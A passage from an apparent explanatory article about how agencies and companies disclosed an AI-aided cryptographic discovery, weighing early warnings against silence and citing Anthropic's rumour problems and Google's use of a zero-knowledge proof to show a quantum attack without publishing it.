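The reassurance was also less reliable because the agencies, by their own account, had reached their assessment in consultation with the technology companies, which had reasons both to play up their discovery and to calm their customers. The White House repeated the reassurance the next day without adding evidence. Meanwhile, Matthew Prince of Cloudflare gave engineers conflicting advice about how urgently to act. He wrote that "we have time", but in another post told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was compromised.

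### Whether to warn before sharing the details

Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and publish once there is a fix. That approach would have worked badly here. The fix has existed since 2024, but installing it everywhere will take years, and if agencies stayed silent until that was done, attackers could go on collecting data that nobody can take back. An early warning also does less harm if it turns out to be wrong, because organisations need to make the change anyway.

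The argument for silence is that hostile researchers would learn from even a vague warning that there is something to find. They may have their own capable AI models, or they may steal the discovery from the company that made the discovery. People also start guessing when a warning is vague, and Sabah reported sharp swings in cryptocurrency prices. Recipients tend to discount a warning they can't check.

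Anthropic had this trouble even though it shared drafts with outside cryptographers and published the papers and proofs. Rumours spread for several days before publication. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why the company had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left it to people like him to reassure cryptocurrency owners. Anthropic might have prevented much of this with one sentence on the Friday saying that no system in use was at risk.

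Google had improved the quantum attack on elliptic curves but did not want to publish the method. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* reported that in the spring Google instead released a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical way to convince others that you have something without showing it to them. Cloudflare cited the news when it brought its own post-quantum deadline forward to 2029. A proof like this lets competitors check a warning without helping anyone carry out the attack.

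If the December discovery allows such a proof, the company that made it could publish one, and nobody would have to rely on Whitehouse's word. Otherwise the agencies could announce when they expect to release the details, or what would have to happen first, such as most web traffic moving to the new standards. A hospital that has paid for an urgent upgrade could then eventually check whether the urgency was justified.
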